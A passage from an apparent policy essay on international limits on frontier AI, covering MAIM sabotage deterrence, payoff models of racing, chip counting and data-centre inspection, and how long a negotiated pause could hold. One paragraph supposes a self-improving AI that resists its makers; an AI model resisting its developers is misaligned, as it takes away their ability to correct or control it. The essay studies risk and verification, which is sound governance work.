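Even if a state recognises the danger in time, it must be willing to attack, and its rival must believe that it is. Wildeford and Delaney doubt both. The Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they were unsure how much AI would change the balance of power. Governments also treat training AI models as normal and missile strikes on data centres as an outrage.

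Sabotage might also fail, or only delay a project until its owners rebuilt it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could reject MAIM altogether and instead protect its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on where the limits lie.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) raises a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage. If the two losses are about the same, the state has little reason to obey.

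Let G be what a state gains if its project succeeds, compared with holding back. L is how much worse off it is after sabotage than if it had held back, and s is the chance that sabotage succeeds. The threat deters when

s ≥ G / (G + L)

If L is zero, sabotage must be certain to succeed. If L is a tenth of G, perhaps because the state has wasted money on the project, sabotage needs at least a 91 percent chance of success. If L equals G, 50 percent is enough. In the earlier nuclear example, where the loss from retaliation was 50 times the possible gain, about 2 percent was enough. A threat that only takes away the project therefore has to be far more reliable than a threat of nuclear retaliation.

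Hendrycks and Khoja respond that, beyond any losses to the project itself, the state would have to spend heavily to protect it and would face steadily stronger pressure from rivals. If the state still refused to negotiate, its rivals would have proof of its intentions and could consider more serious measures. Even if these measures did not stop the project, they would slow it down and might steer its owners away from the most dangerous methods.

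These measures do raise L, but a state that threatens a more severe response would suffer more from the conflict that followed, and its rival may be less likely to believe the threat. Slowing a project is a more modest aim and easier to achieve. Governments already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks, so some interference is likely whatever they think of MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Governments may come to accept this, but they would have to do so before the bid succeeded. A government that still regarded AI training as ordinary business would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

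### How long projects would stay vulnerable

MAIM works best while advanced AI depends on a few enormous data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this to change, because chips and algorithms keep improving and developers are learning to train models across several sites. If a project needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves every year, it would need about 3,100 after five years, which a government could hide much more easily. A threat against large data centres could delay superintelligence, but probably not prevent it for good.

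Better security could also make MAIM more dangerous before making it unworkable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a project might use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in its software. If cyberattacks and covert interference no longer worked, a state unsure what its rival was doing in a particular building would have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

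Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to hold for some years, not decades. During that time, the fear of sabotage would give states a reason to open their projects to inspection. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors suggests that states could agree to keep their chips concentrated so that each project remained vulnerable to sabotage.

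Keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage would be harder than keeping cities vulnerable to missiles. The ABM Treaty only required each superpower to give up a defence it could not have afforded anyway. AI developers have good reasons to improve their security and can afford some of the improvements. *Superintelligence Strategy* urges them to protect their models from terrorists and other criminals. MAIM would require security strong enough to stop such groups but too weak to stop a major government, and that level might be difficult to maintain.

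Other researchers at RAND propose making AI projects harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War and proposes a more resilient AI industry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Their approach is closer to Wohlstetter's advice to protect the weapons that an enemy might want to destroy first. A state has less reason to attack a project in a crisis if the attack would achieve little. But protecting missiles preserved each side's ability to punish the other, while protecting AI projects would remove the threat that MAIM depends on. The lagging state would then need another way to respond to a rival that broke an agreement, such as resuming its own research.

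### A danger that needs no retaliation

A state that builds superintelligence might lose control of it. People could come to depend on AI systems they no longer direct, or a system that improved itself quickly could resist its makers. The harm could spread to every country, including those that had kept to an agreement. The lagging state would not need weapons, and nobody would have to decide to retaliate, so a government that believed in the danger could not dismiss it as a bluff.

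Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this danger to argue that racing is against each side's interests. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 when both hold back, 2 when both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1, because a race makes disaster more likely. That change alone would leave the prisoner's dilemma in place, but they also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

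In their tables, the danger comes mainly from a race between two states, but one reckless project could be enough to cause it. Suppose losing control gives each side a payoff of −20, and each project that goes ahead has the same independent chance of causing it. With the original payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 without a disaster, each government's best choice would be as follows.

| Chance that a project causes disaster | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
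|---|---|---|
| 2% | Race | Race |
| 6% | Hold back | Race |
| 12% | Hold back | Hold back |

At 2 percent the danger deters neither government, and at 12 percent each would hold back even without an agreement. At 6 percent the two governments are in an assurance game, so the shared danger would support an agreement as long as each side could tell whether the other was keeping it.

The result changes greatly if a government fears domination by its rival almost as much as disaster, valuing it at −10 instead of 0. At a 6 percent risk of disaster, it would still hold back if its rival did, but if its rival raced, it would race too, even at a 50 percent risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a risk of 10 percent or more. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton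 set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 12 percent and the other at 2 percent, the second will race and may see the first one's warnings as an attempt to slow it down. Nuclear weapons caused less disagreement because both governments had seen what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments have no comparable evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has built it.

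The risk of losing control of an AI would also be an unreliable punishment for cheating. The harm depends on how dangerous a project is, whether or not it breaks a treaty, so a state that considered its system safe could exceed an agreed limit and expect no penalty. Research that made AI easier to control would reduce the risk of disaster, but if the risk fell from 6 percent to 2, each government in the example would have a reason to race again, whatever the other did.

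## Whether a limit on AI could be monitored and a breach answered in time

A government can answer a breach of an AI limit only if it finds the breach early enough to catch up. The nuclear treaties made breaches easier to find by limiting objects that a satellite could count. Most proposals for AI would limit the nearest equivalent, the specialised chips that companies use by the tens of thousands to train their most capable models.

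### Counting chips instead of missiles

Baker's review of nuclear monitoring, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), found that the strongest system for each type of treaty had no known major failure and caught every known attempt at a serious violation. Weaker systems failed. IAEA inspectors at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to some of them. Outsiders learned how advanced the programme was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency then gained more power to look for undeclared sites.

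Baker concludes that governments could manage the main difficulties of verifying limits on large-scale AI training if they prepared an affordable way to inspect chips without exposing the owners' secrets, and a modest inspection system that they could strengthen later. This cautious optimism rests on a record that cannot include violations nobody found.

| | Silos and missile submarines, 1970s | AI chips and data centres, 2026 |
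|---|---|---|
| Number | About 4,000 launchers on both sides | About 20 million chips worldwide |
| Where they come from | Silos dug on site, submarines from a few shipyards | Almost all from one company's factories |
| Visible from orbit | Yes, during construction | Large data centres yes, small ones no |
| Civilian use | None | Extensive |
| What the count misses | Warheads on each missile | Algorithms and software |

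Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a chip limit into three tasks: ensuring that declared chips do only permitted work, following every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and finding undeclared chips. They consider the first two feasible today. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a data centre. New chips are relatively easy to follow because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

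The hardest part of monitoring a limit is finding undeclared chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. It looked only for large sites, so governments could find many more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after a closer search.

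Satellites find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one small test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

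These results assume that the owner is not trying to hide. If a government were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. How much harm such a cluster could do depends on the limit. Existing proposals would ban training runs that exceed a set number of calculations, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 depending on the proposal. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach three of these limits if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated maximum.

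| Hidden H100s | To reach 10^24 | To reach 10^25 | To reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A limit of 10^27 operations would be easier to monitor than a limit of 10^24, because inspectors would only have to look for very large secret sites, not ones that are indistinguishable from supermarkets in satellite images. But the higher limit would also permit more powerful AI, and as algorithms improve, negotiators would have to keep lowering it to rule out the same capabilities.

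### What a chip count leaves out

Just as MIRVs put more warheads on the same number of launchers, a better algorithm lets the same chips train a more capable model.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of those advances. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world.

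SALT II dealt with hidden warheads by counting what each side had flight-tested, and large experiments might similarly reveal hidden algorithms. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, and some of the most important ones bring their full benefit only at large scale. A cheater could therefore develop an algorithm in secret but might have to risk discovery to find out whether it worked. Researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on large experiments, so it is uncertain how much protection this gives.

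Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has helped draft a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes restricting some research as well as chips. Scher's paper lists 28 ways to support the research restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, inspectors based inside AI companies and software that scans code for forbidden work. Perhaps tens of thousands of people could advance the most capable systems, few enough for governments to watch. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort spent on it to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Criminalising it would also do little to help a rival detect a secret project run by the other government.

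AI systems are also taking over more of the research. They are much easier to copy and hide than scientists, especially if they can run on ordinary computers. But monitoring an AI system closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring a person.

Copying also makes a breach harder to undo. Under the INF Treaty, each side could watch the other destroy its missiles, but a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy before inspectors arrive. Shutting down the data centre would stop further training there but would not remove the copies. The other side would need to act before the training finished or build a comparable model of its own.

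### When civilian and military uses look alike

Almost every military technology has some civilian use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features determine how much this hampers arms control. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A technology that is hard to distinguish needs closer inspection, and inspecting a widely used one is more dangerous because inspectors will see much else. Vaynman and Volpe applied this framework to 24 technologies and found the following pattern.

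| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits with several kinds of monitoring | Warships: limits that rivals checked from outside |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear materials: limits with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from about 1970: almost no limits |

Soviet missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets between the early 1960s and the early 1970s. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for both, which is one reason the freeze that the United States proposed in 1964 called for inspectors. By the early 1970s its ICBMs stood in silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. This change helped make SALT possible, along with the better satellites that Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

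The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviet delegation wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration thought inspectors would learn too much about other American systems. The same two governments agreed to missile inspections in 1987, so hostility between them cannot fully explain the failure over satellites.

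Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to belong in the same category as satellites and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess, although a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. The argument is persuasive for a ban on military uses, since the difference between software that plans deliveries and software that selects targets may lie deep in the code.

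It is weaker against a limit on all large training runs. Inspectors would not need to tell military runs from civilian ones, because the limit would cover both. They would still have to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, which can use the same chips. Governments would also have to give up civilian benefits in exchange for the simpler rule. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) points out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The more medicines and products a government loses under a limit, the lower its payoff from complying (C) and the greater its temptation to cheat.

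### Inspecting a data centre without exposing its secrets

The transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is at least as serious for AI as it was for missiles. Inspectors who counted the warheads on a missile had no way to take the missile, but a spy inside a data centre might be able to steal the model itself. Visitors could also learn how to sabotage the site, which would matter a great deal if states were threatening each other's AI projects, as MAIM proposes.

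It should be easier to reveal where data centres are than to show what their chips are doing. The largest centres are already visible from orbit, and Baker notes that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. To monitor the chips' use, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several layers of checks, including mechanisms on the chips, network taps and sensors outside them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If one layer failed, another might still catch the cheater.

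Each side would suspect a monitoring chip made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without needing a chip that both sides trust. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it does not reveal the contents. Inspectors could keep the fingerprints, choose some at random, and ask the owner to repeat the work behind them under supervision. They would need to take away only a yes or no on whether the results matched the fingerprints and the work was lawful.

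If 300 random checks all came out clean, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the work was forbidden. But in a data centre with a million chips, 1 percent of the work equals 10,000 chips running full time, about as many as in the smallest secret site that satellites can reliably find. Inspectors would need 30,000 clean checks to rule out forbidden work on more than the equivalent of 100 chips with the same confidence. Random checks also would not find undeclared clusters.

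Only some of these methods are ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers ordinary site visits possible today, but they need many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It quotes another study as saying that the strictest audits, meant to expose active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising verification on exported chips, whose location and use the United States already wants to check. That would follow Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system. But a customer who accepts inspection to buy chips is in a different position from a great power opening its most advanced laboratory to a rival.

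Inspectors also have to be competent and free to act. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual readings from power grids or chips trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

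### How long a pause could hold

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much time the other side would have to respond if monitoring revealed a breach, and whether the monitoring would be worthwhile. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project research group, prompted the paper. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

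In Gan's main example, a leader and a follower both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, but it has fewer left to absorb as it closes the gap. It would therefore need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. Those 12 months are the leader's response window, w, at the start of the pause.

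Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal a continuing breach. The chance of discovering the breach within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater who is discovered in time ends up in a race and receives R, and one who is not receives T. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T

This can be rearranged as

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

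The quantity ξ measures the temptation to break out. A greater temptation or a shorter window requires more monitoring. But each country also has to pay for the monitoring, at a price of η per unit, and it will not pay more than it gains by avoiding a race. So

m ≤ (C − R) / η

An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions. Gan sets C at 2.5, T at 3.2, R at 1 and η at 27. With these values, ξ is about 0.383 and the most that either country will accept is about 0.0556. Both conditions can then hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

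| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed | Most that both will pay for | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.0556 | No |

The window shrinks because the number of chips keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so it closes the same gap in less time. After month 18.9, the burden of the necessary monitoring exceeds the benefit of the agreement. The next table shows how that date changes when one assumption changes.

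| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart its research | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. That raises C, which weakens the temptation to cheat and makes both countries willing to pay for more monitoring. A faster restart helps too, but the model leaves out that a country that keeps its researchers and chips ready to resume work is also better prepared to cheat.

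In this model the window closes only because computing power grows, so a treaty that also stopped the growth in chips would address the cause. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey include caps on chip production. Such a cap would be costly because ordinary customers use the same chips.

Gan invented the payoffs and says that no evidence guides the values behind them, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The general result, that growing computing power shortens the time to respond, is much more reliable than any of the dates.

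In the example, the minimum level of monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a breach in time at the start of the pause. That is enough to make cheating worse than complying, on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The most monitoring both countries will accept raises the chance only to about 49 percent. A government that feared permanent domination might well refuse a pause with those odds. The price η covers only money and staff, so the countries might accept even less monitoring if inspectors could also steal secrets.

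The threat to resume racing may not be credible either. In the wider scenario from which Gan takes many of the numbers, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart the race, as in the game of Chicken. Safety research during the pause would make a race less deadly, and the threat would become credible after 6.1 months. The agreement could hold only from then until month 10.4.

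Gan's assumption that the leader has lost once the follower overtakes it works in the other direction. In the main example, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if it waited until the pause ended after 36 months. If only that achievement mattered, a secret advance by the follower would not be decisive, and the follower would have much less reason to attempt one. The length of the response window therefore depends on what a state can do with a temporary lead, which nobody yet knows.

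### Closer rivals have less time

Rough equality helped produce the SALT agreements, because neither side would accept a freeze that left it far behind. In Gan's model, by contrast, an agreement gets harder to maintain as the gap between the rivals narrows. A follower that is six months behind, but has as many chips as the leader and does not need the leader's ideas, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the two countries will pay for at the assumed price.

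If the countries are equal in capability too, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. Whether the agreement can work then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. It can last until month 12.4 if a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, but it cannot begin if six months would be enough.

The two findings concern different problems. Parity made the superpowers willing to sign, while a gap in AI gives the leader time to respond to a breach. The superpowers could have both parity and time to respond, because even a slow response to extra missiles was usually good enough. In AI, a small lead might grow, because better systems speed up research on their successors.

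A large gap also brings back the problem of the early 1960s. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Whichever country was behind in AI could see a freeze the same way. Gan's model largely avoids this objection by assuming that the two countries would get equal shares of influence if they raced. If the leader would get 60 percent, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the last possible month falls from 18.9 to 2.9. Conditions for an agreement would be best if the follower were well behind today but expected to do as well as the leader in a race.

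Current estimates of the American lead over China do not agree even on its direction:

- *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese models scored 6 percent below American ones in June, compared with 10 to 15 percent on average over the previous year.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, put the difference at about 3 percent in October.
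- Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses an estimate of about seven months.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

Converting a difference in test scores into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy. The tests also leave out models that companies have not released. Chip counts are a clearer measure, but incomplete. Epoch AI's figures include 1.12 million chips, about 6 percent of the world total, that it could attribute to China but not to a particular company. Chinese companies may also own other chips or rent chips abroad.

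In Gan's formulas, computing power matters as much as the lead itself. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, the leader would need a minimum lead before an agreement could begin: 11.6 months over a follower with equal computing power, 7.3 months over one with half as much, or 4.9 months over one with a quarter. A seven-month lead would therefore be enough only in the last case. These are months of progress during the rapid advance that Gan imagines, so they are only roughly comparable to today's estimates.

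The crackdown on distillation could lengthen or shorten the window. If Chinese companies lose access to American ideas and cannot replace them, they will take longer to catch up. In the main example, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas lengthens the window from 12 months to 14.9. But if the crackdown pushes them to make the same progress through their own research, they will depend less on the leader and could advance faster during a pause.

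### Terms for leaving

A pause also needs some way to end. None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes a test for whether its purpose has been achieved. Their terms for ending mostly cover a member that wants to leave early. That suited the nuclear treaties, because their makers did not expect missiles to become harmless. An AI limit is different because research might eventually make more powerful systems safe enough to build.

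Finke recommends a five-year limit on computing power. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it does not show that AI has become safe. Finke also warns that companies expecting the limit to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race.

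A member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke intends this for cases where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when such a country began building would be free to respond by the time it finished. The notice period is shorter than the six months in START I and the Interim Agreement, but longer than the three months in New START. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

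If one of two rivals in the agreement gave four months' notice that it was leaving, this would protect the other only if the one leaving could not use the time to buy chips and build data centres. A rule against expanding data centres during the notice period would prevent some of this.

Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for complying. Gan relies on the threat of a renewed race, which gives a cheater more to lose. Either way, a five-year term is much longer than Gan's 18.9 months. The members could shorten the term, hold reviews and require faster monitoring at each one, or limit the growth in chips.

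### The pacing proposals of 2026

Most of the year's proposals for slowing AI were less ambitious than Plan A. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the legislation would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

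According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Established companies could benefit from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, whether or not those rules would make AI safer.

The geopolitical objection is more relevant to a treaty. If only American companies slow down, China may overtake them. Three waits of 60 to 90 days would total six to nine months, about as long as the estimated American lead. The United States would lose less of that lead if Chinese companies depended on American ideas, since they would slow down too.

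Gan finds that rules in one country can increase the danger to everyone. In Gan's model, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If only the leading country has to do its research with older AI models, a rule somewhat like Amodei's wait, the chance rises to 87 percent. If the leader instead slows down whenever the monthly risk passes a ceiling, it rises to 97 percent. Both rules slow the leader mostly late in development, when AI is most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. An early 12-month pause by the leader lowers the chance to 29 percent. But all these results assume that the danger ends when one country completes the most advanced system. If the follower carries on afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is above 90 percent under all of these policies.

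A joint pause avoids the problem of a rival that keeps developing AI, but it needs more cooperation than the two countries have shown. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both countries had expressed concern about the risks. Finke notes that earlier in the year the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but doubted an international agreement was feasible.

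The history of inspection somewhat supports their doubts. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements and found that 17 new ones with independent verification appeared in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They think such agreements need both mutual trust and a shared sense of vulnerability. The superpowers agreed to limits in 1972 with very little trust, but they did not need inspectors, whereas a strict limit on AI would need them inside data centres from the start.
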